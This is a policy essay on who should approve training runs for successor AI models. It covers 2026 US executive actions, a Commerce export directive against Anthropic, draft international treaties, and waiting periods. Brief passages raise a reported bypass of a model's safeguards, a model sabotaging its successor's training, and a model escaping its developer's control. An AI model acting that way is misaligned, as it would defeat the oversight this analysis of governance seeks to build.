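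A licensing system can be weak on one of these marks and still be a licensing system. With none of them, an official could refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one for any reason, and no outsider could tell. The marks are about procedure, so a secret, unexplained decision could still be right.

### The June order

Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May, but called off the ceremony because he feared the text would threaten America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Under this version, the government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer gave it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence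 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were "covered frontier models".

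A president can direct federal agencies but generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, and this order imposed none. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", but the order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing of model development or release.

The order is almost entirely about release. Developers who took part would also talk to officials about whether models still under development met the threshold, so the government might hear about Model B before month 10 of the imagined cycle. Developers would not ask it whether B should exist. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, went further, using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report their largest training runs. Under that order, officials would have known about B's run by month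 3, but could not have refused it.

### The directive against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive an unprecedented use of export control law.

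Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence because they might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

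Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department often sends private letters of this second kind to chip makers about specific customers in China. This letter instead covered every foreigner in the world. It also treated typing a question to a model on an American server as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control such remote use, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

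Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending an 18-day standoff.

The directive restricted internal use, the step at month 8 of the imagined cycle, but didn't forbid any training. For two weeks, an engineer from India working in San Francisco couldn't lawfully use Mythos 5 to help build its successor, though an American colleague could. This was probably a side effect of export law, which counts showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A later administration could impose the same restriction deliberately, which would harm frontier developers because they employ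 many foreign researchers. Export law would be much less useful for controlling a training run that American staff conducted on American chips.

A customer was the first to challenge the directive in court. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suit, brought by an American legal software firm with developers in Canada. Such a case is hard to win because the export control statute exempts the department from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution. Lutnick also withdrew the directive less than a week after news of the suit, which left much less for a judge to decide.

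### Requests, partner lists and a framework nobody could copy

In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

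The government had used no legal power over GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed with what had happened to Anthropic in mind, which seems likely. But Axios's source said that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the launch before the directive, so fear may not have been its only reason.

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, which ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said that companies would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. Officials had just launched Gold Eagle, a programme to find and fix software flaws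 in partnership with private companies. According to one source, it would put the White House in charge of deciding who gets access to the models.

A White House official denied that the government grants approvals and said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate, because the official was describing formal authority, which companies still had, while CNBC's sources were describing who actually decided.

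The administration finished its testing framework in early August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework, based on accounts from people who knew about the meeting. The framework covers closed models, which users can't download, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it defines neither term clearly. Companies can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials prefer versions close to launch. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models.

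During the review, access to the model would be limited and logged, and Nolan thinks this might apply to the developer's own staff. If so, sending B for review at month 9 would stop B's work on C for up to 30 days, although the review wasn't designed to impose a waiting period. B would already have been working on C for a month by then, and a developer that never released B could avoid the review entirely.

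Companies didn't get a copy of the framework, and attendees couldn't photograph it, so they were relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026). They also didn't know how to contact the government about a new model or who would review it. One source described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" and asked which models it covered and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Conner's Center for American Progress article argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amounted to one. From the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion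 by 26 June, citing the Anthropic directive and the limits on GPT-5.6.

| Step in 2026 | Power used | Legal basis | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Invitation to share models | The president's authority over agencies | Release |
| Anthropic directive, 12 to 30 June | Licence requirement for one company | Export control law, read in a new way | Customers' access and internal use by foreign staff |
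| GPT-5.6 limits, 26 June to 8 July | Request | None | Release |
| Partner lists, reported in July | Approval of early users, which the White House denies | None made public | Early access |
| Testing framework, August | Voluntary review | The June order | Release, and perhaps staff access during review |

The arrangement has at most one and a half of the four marks. The 30-day limit is a deadline of sorts, but it applies to a voluntary review and didn't protect Anthropic, whose models were already on sale. Companies can go to court, though with the difficulties that Legion LegalTech faced. The government has published neither its criteria nor its reasons. The White House accord of September promised audits inside the companies but didn't supply the criteria or reasons either.

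### How well the executive judged, and how fast

Speed was the administration's strongest point. It took a model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening, whereas a new regulation often takes a year or more. It also reversed itself quickly, holding GPT-5.6 back for only 12 days. An approver of successor training would benefit from being able to stop a run the same day, because a run that has started to go wrong would otherwise continue until a hearing.

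The administration's expertise was narrower. The NSA probably knows as much about hacking as anyone, so it is a sensible judge of whether a model is dangerously good at it. But the classified test covers only cyber abilities, so officials couldn't use it to learn whether Model A might sabotage the training of Model B, or whether anyone at the developer understood B's training code. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, is part of an agency that the June order only required the lead departments to consult. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries ran the work jointly, and no one office had full responsibility.

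It's hard to say whether the one outright refusal was a good decision. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was behind the directive and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. But Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, and Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. Since the Commerce Department never published its side, its decision to withdraw the directive after 18 days could mean either that Anthropic fixed something serious or that the alarm was mistaken.

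The administration was independent of the companies in that it held no shares in them and was willing to refuse two of the richest. It was less independent of their views on the rules. Axios reports that companies objected to a draft of the August framework. Trump also worried openly about slowing American AI, and his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that restricting access risked departing from the strategy for winning the race with China (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

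The administration was also already fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, after a contract dispute. In late August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for public criticism (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on excluding Anthropic's models (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic asked it to reconsider. These cases concern military purchasing, so they don't show that the June directive was also retaliation, but they do give people a reason to suspect it. Publishing the reasons for the directive would have been the easiest way to address that suspicion. The dispute was still going seven months after the designation, which shows how slow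 the courts are compared with the executive.

### Quick and flexible, or secret and arbitrary

The first argument for this approach is that there was no alternative. Anthropic announced in April that an earlier Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and Congress had passed no law under which anyone could respond. The administration used its existing powers to impose a ban, then loosened it as it learned more, first exempting a list of partners and later allowing normal sale. A statute written in April might have fixed the wrong threshold for years. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The president is also elected, unlike a company's directors or its head of safety.

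Some secrecy is reasonable too. Publishing the test questions would help a developer train its model to pass them without making it safer, and might show foreign hackers what to look for. These risks justify hiding the questions, but they don't justify hiding who must be tested, who grades the tests, or how to appeal.

Secrecy also weakens the argument from elections. The framework was still unpublished three weeks before the November midterms, so voters couldn't judge it, and Trump can't run for president again. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote on X, as quoted by Nolan, that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what's in it.

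Critics also call the process arbitrary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted that it would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach (Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026)). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the June order a step in the right direction but warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against companies it was clashing with.

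Unequal access to information also favours large companies, even if no official intends it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a left-right coalition wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up can't prepare for a review whose rules it has never seen. Some open-weight developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Officials can also favour some companies when they choose trusted partners, because a bank with early access to a strong hacking model can find and fix its own weaknesses before its competitors can.

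Writing the power into law would be a fairly simple remedy for most of these problems. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency. Anthropic, on the day it received the directive, said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would keep much of the speed if it let officials act first and explain themselves within days. To cover successor training, it would also have to apply to models that a company never releases.

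## International bodies compared with national approval

Even a good American law would apply only to developers that the United States can control. If a regulator in Washington refused the training run for Model B, a company in another country could launch a similar run the next month. A common response is that approval should be international, but international arrangements differ widely in who makes the decision.

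### Four designs, by who says yes

| Design | Who permits a training run | If governments disagree | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | The national regulator | Each country decides for itself, and inspectors report breaches | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Treaty body | International officials | The treaty's voting rule settles it | International Seabed Authority |
| Joint project | The project's own council | They argue inside one organisation | The Baruch Plan of 1946, never adopted |
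| Bilateral bargain | The American and Chinese governments | The run waits, or the deal breaks | American–Soviet arms treaties |

An international inspectorate leaves approval with national governments. National regulators license nuclear reactors, while International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors use seals, cameras and material accounts to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. An AI equivalent would check that each country's regulator requires permits in practice and that no company trains models in an undeclared data centre. If the American regulator followed its own procedures and approved a reckless training run, the inspectors would have no violation to report.

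A treaty body would itself decide whether to approve AI-driven training of successor models. Companies need similar permission from the International Seabed Authority to explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters. But the United States never joined the treaty that created the authority, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for the same seabed.

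In a joint project, one organisation owned by its member states would train all frontier models, and everyone else would have to stop. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a project, called MAGIC, in 2023. It would end the race between companies, but the same organisation would both approve and train the models, so it would have much the same conflict of interest as a company's leaders.

A bilateral deal is the easiest to negotiate because only two governments have to agree. But the rest of the world would share the risk of any training run the two approved and have no vote on it.

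### A draft treaty that needs two signatures

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think the first superintelligence is likely to be beyond human control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles with commentary and precedents. The treaty has no expiry date, and they expect to need it for potentially decades. Its rules depend on how much computation a training run uses:

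| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Over 10^24 | Banned |
| Over 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The main ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in S. 2938, so it would rule out Model B. A developer could not apply for permission, though there are exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

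Suppose a company wants to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^23 operations. Its government reports the run to the treaty's technical body, along with all the training code and data. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Before the run can start, an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data centre, must approve it in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. The technical body can also pause the run later if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

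Under the draft, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would set policy and could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could act only if both countries agreed, so the treaty body would work more like a bilateral agreement with an international staff. Scher and colleagues say the council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and none of them has a veto.

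Limiting computation wouldn't be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the monitoring threshold. The draft therefore also restricts research on better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so this is at least imaginable.

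Each country would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites open to inspectors. A group that stayed just under that limit would need about two years to complete a banned training run.

A weakness in the procedure for inspecting suspected secret sites is that China and the United States could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, but only after the council has agreed to the inspection. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

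The draft makes up for this by letting countries act alone. Both powers would keep using their own intelligence services to look for forbidden projects. Any member with credible evidence of one could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are hard to make work, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

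The draft is most outdated on the point that matters most for AI-driven successor training. It mainly restricts training, because in August 2025 running the existing models did not seem to speed up AI research much. But Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and an inspector can't easily tell whether a model running on a company's chips is answering customers or designing its successor. The draft requires operators to switch chips off if inspectors can't get enough assurance about their use. Read strictly, that rule might now apply to a lot of ordinary commercial computing. Scher and colleagues had warned that a treaty signed after AI could automate research would need more invasive controls.

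### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, published a rival proposal in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and presents it as a story in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the proposal's call for a "verified slowdown". In the story, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

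Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes how it works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides audit. Existing companies keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but have almost no vote.

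Model B could be legal under Plan A if it stayed below the limit. The plan doesn't require the United States and China to both approve each run, so most decisions would stay with national regulators. The two governments would only have to agree on the limit and on any practice that one of them wants to ban.

Plan A is vague about how countries would agree on which training methods to allow. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make models that keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban on condition that the United States bans it too. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is what happens without a deal. Under the deal, each country would have made it possible for the other to cripple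 its data centres, so both would want to know beforehand how they would settle disputes. The essay adds that experts would disagree about whether a training method is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness plus case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but it barely answers the question of who would approve a particular training run. The openness is also doubtful. The plan would eventually make AI research public, but Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR employee, describes this as very hard to achieve and limited third-party auditing as more likely.

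### The argument for approval above the state

The case for taking the decision away from national governments can be put in four steps:

1. A dangerous successor model could harm people in every country.
2. A national approver gives too little weight to harm to foreigners.
3. Rivalry between countries makes national approvers lenient.
4. So the power to approve should sit above states.

Many harms cross borders without requiring a world regulator. After the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an American certificate, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, China's regulator grounded it two days before the FAA did. It could do so because each country controls its own airspace. This power to refuse is enough for ordinary faults but not for catastrophes. A country can keep out an aircraft much more easily than a computer worm or an engineered virus, and it has no way to refuse a model that escapes from its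 developer's control in California.

A national regulator that ignores foreigners will accept too much risk if its country keeps an outsized share of the gains. The approver described earlier accepts a run with a 70% chance of being good as long as the possible harm is less than 2.3 times the benefit. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If its regulator counted only Americans, and Americans received half of the benefit and 4% of the harm, the regulator would accept a harm of up to 29 times the benefit. If Americans received only 4% of the benefit as well, the limit would return to 2.3 times. This distortion matters most for middling disasters, such as a model that shuts down foreign hospitals and banks. It matters less for the worst outcomes, because even a regulator who cared only about Americans would have ample reason to refuse a run that might kill everyone.

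Trump's talk of winning the AI race makes it unlikely that the United States would refuse approval. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, because a country wins nothing if it loses control of its own AI.

A cautious government may also have more time than it thinks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, which initially gets 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up and needs 12 months to catch up. However, the paper also finds that when the follower keeps racing, a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes can raise the total risk of catastrophe while lowering the leader's own, because it slows the leader late on, when the follower can draw level with very capable models. These figures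 come from an illustrative scenario, but they make the third step more plausible than the objection to it.

Even so, this argument doesn't show that an international body should approve training runs. If rivalry is the problem, the United States and China could promise to apply the same rules and let inspectors check, while each kept approving its own companies' runs. The case for an international body is stronger if the bigger problem is that countries neglect the risks to foreigners, because the body could give the people who bear those risks a vote. None of the detailed proposals gives those people much say. The draft treaty and Plan A both leave the decisions to the two countries that would gain most from a new model.

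### Objections from practice

**Verification.** Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. If a country had two million such chips and hid the 1.5% that Plan A expects to go undetected, those 30,000 chips, working together at half their theoretical speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about eleven weeks, though they would be hard to hide in one place. Plan A estimates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to produce a runaway improvement in AI, because research takes far more than one training run, but better methods would shorten that.

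In Gan's model, both countries pause but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheated could catch up with the frozen frontier ever faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. In Gan's main example, a deal stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. If those costs halve, it stays worthwhile for 31.8 months, and if they double, a deal is not worth them even at the start. Both periods are shorter than Plan A's 60-month pause. The remedy may be to slow the growth in chips, and the draft treaty lets its council cap chip production for roughly this reason. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the risk that inspectors might see military secrets.

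Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspection can show that a country has broken its promise, but doesn't give either side a reason to keep wanting the deal as leaders and technology change. Astral Codex Ten replies that the work should be finished before the deal decays, since the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the American–Russian strategic arms treaties held for a few decades.

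The effect of a veto depends on what the body is deciding. If a treaty requires both powers to approve a training run, a deadlock stops the run, which is the cautious result. But if both must also approve an inspection or a penalty, a power that breaks the treaty can block it. A better treaty would require joint approval for training runs but not for inspections.

Negotiation is slow too. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty took nine years of on-and-off talks, while the imagined developer goes from Model A to Model B in ten months. Scher and colleagues propose a staged path, in which governments first share information and warn each other of large runs, then test ways to verify limits, and only then sign an agreement. Preparing the technical parts now would be quicker, so that leaders who became frightened would have something to sign.

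Many people would object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres on any terms, and to giving an authoritarian government a permanent say over what American companies build. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking chips and researchers creates openings for abuse, but argue that without a treaty, a handful of people at one company might end up controlling superintelligence, which they think is worse. The critic of Plan A worries that equipment that lets governments check what chips are doing could also let them read what ordinary users ask an AI. A co-author replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing.

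A shortage of experts would be a smaller obstacle for an international inspectorate than for a treaty body that judged individual training plans. Inspectors would count chips, read power meters and check seals, which takes engineers and accountants, whom the IAEA already trains. A body that judged plans would have to assess whether one model might sabotage the training of another. It would need to hire from the few people who can do this, whom companies and national regulators are also competing for, and China and the United States would each want to choose some of them.

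### Democracies first, or China at once

Amodei's plan puts international agreement last, although he says the steps need not come strictly in order. The step after embedded evaluators is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help where the law makes cooperation difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a tougher idea, in which Washington secures its lead and then oversees an international safety regime from a "position of strength".

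Starting with allies has advantages. They already share intelligence and trust each other's courts, and American companies could begin without waiting for Beijing. A group that includes the makers of the most advanced chips and of the machines that produce them would also have bargaining power.

Lifland thinks national approval alone doesn't buy enough time. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter than that, so an international deal is "likely required". He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or the draft treaty, which his group calls Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

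The two men disagree mostly about how much time safety needs. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that China's average lag since 2023 is seven months. Even Amodei's lower figure of one year is longer than that lead, and it is about as long as Gan's follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped completely. Pacing is gentler than stopping, and tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead. But on these numbers, Amodei's own plan seems to need coordination with China, and leaving that until last is risky.

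A critic of Plan A doubts that China, a rising power eight months behind, would accept one of the most intrusive deals in history to avoid a defeat it may not expect. The reply was that the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. That is probably right, but it also means that the leading side has less reason to want one.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once to put a dangerous new technology under an authority above states. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. It would have been both a joint project and a treaty body. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States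 would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko offered the Soviet alternative, which reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. On 1 July, while the talks were under way, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

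Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted a better offer. Some blame Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, which he had added to the proposals in an earlier American report. Others think Stalin, whose bomb project was already running, would have refused any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet territory. This view is hard to rule out, and if it is right, the details of the plan mattered little.

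Today's proposals avoid some of the mistakes of the 1946 Baruch Plan, in which the United States asked the Soviet Union to give up a weapon it hadn't built yet, while the United States kept its own in the meantime. The draft treaty would freeze both sides at the same time, and Plan A would bring them level. Scher and colleagues have also given up on abolishing the veto, which is realistic, and propose a right to bomb data centres instead. Rivals have become much more willing to accept inspections since Stalin's time. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at each other's missile sites, and in the 1990s they carried out hundreds of visits under the strategic arms treaty.

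But that took 41 years from Baruch's speech. The arrangements that eventually worked were an inspectorate, the IAEA, and bilateral bargains between the two powers, which counts against the more ambitious designs. They didn't entirely stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired. The world has survived these new nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues think it wouldn't survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence, so the IAEA's record isn't good enough for them. Anyone who expects smaller, more recoverable failures from AI can reasonably accept a similar record.

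### What exists in late 2026

No international body can approve or refuse a training run. The most important recent step came during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both but called the subject AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the visit, economic officials meeting in New York had discussed early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

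The US-China AI communication channel is useful if an American company's agents attack Chinese computers and Beijing needs to know quickly that nobody ordered it. It doesn't require either government to tell the other about a training run, let alone wait for a reply. The summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

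The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research and may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Neither body covers military AI or can inspect companies. Even so, the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. A separate network of government AI safety institutes, which began in 2024, compares testing methods. China was not a founding member.

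*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty, records UN Secretary-General António Guterres's support for an AI agency similar to the IAEA. He could recommend one, but only member states could create it. On 23 September 2026, while Xi was in Washington, technology chief executives urged the UN to act, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). General Assembly resolutions on AI don't bind governments. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

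## How long approval takes and what delay achieves

An approver's speed can mean how long it takes to answer a request, to stop a run, or to change its own rules. Company leaders look much faster than a treaty body, but an approver can be fast at one of these and very slow at another. For example, the US Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline in a single evening, but American law still has no procedure for approving a training run.

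### Answering, stopping and changing the rules

These estimates are rough, and they assume that each approver already has the legal powers it would need.

| Approver | Answers a request in | Stops a run in | Changes its rules in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Hours to days | Minutes to hours | Weeks |
| Board | Days, or up to two months without a special meeting | A day | One meeting |
| Safety staff with a veto | Days to weeks | Minutes to hours | However long management or the board takes |
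| National regulator | One to ten months | Hours to days | One to several years |
| International body | Probably months | Hours with inspectors on site, a year or more if a council must vote | Years |

Figures for how long a regulator takes to approve something come from other industries. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and on a priority drug within six. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to grant Southern Nuclear licences for two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide such applications within 18 months. Manufacturers often can't tell how long they will wait. *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines* (Ryan, 2026) reports on a bill that would make the FAA publish a certification plan and expected time ranges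 for new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis.

Current AI proposals allow much less time, from the 30 days in Trump's June order to the 90 days at the top of Amodei's range. A regulator could probably work that fast if it already knew the project. The FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the companies applied on 20 November 2020, having followed the trials for months. Evaluators inside an AI company could give a regulator the same early knowledge of a project.

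How quickly an activity is stopped depends mostly on how quickly someone notices a problem. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing a top-priority alert helps only if its monitors raise one. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash, then grounded it three days after the second. Officials at international bodies also usually can't punish the breaches they find. The IAEA's board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, but the Security Council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006.

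Company leaders can change their rules fastest, as Anthropic did when it altered its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. That speed isn't always an advantage. A critic complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

Public rules have the opposite fault of being slow to change. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 new federal rules had taken about four years on average. Treaty lists can also be slow to catch up. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list in November 2019, 20 months after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that passing a bill may come to take longer than a generation of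 models. A law could avoid some of this delay by fixing the procedure and letting an agency adjust the numbers.

### What a waiting period buys

Amodei's waiting period would keep a new model out of research on later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Nobody has to answer a request, so a slow agency can't hold up a developer by accident. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons to control the chain reaction.

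Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts it with the longer wait Amodei recommends for everyone and attributes the difference to pressure from competition and investors. Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait over time. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

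The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of all three measures with its model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Lifland gives the results:

| Measure | What it applies to | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Every improvement to a model, from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
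| Wait of 14 days | Every new model throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Pre-training put off by 6 weeks | One run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

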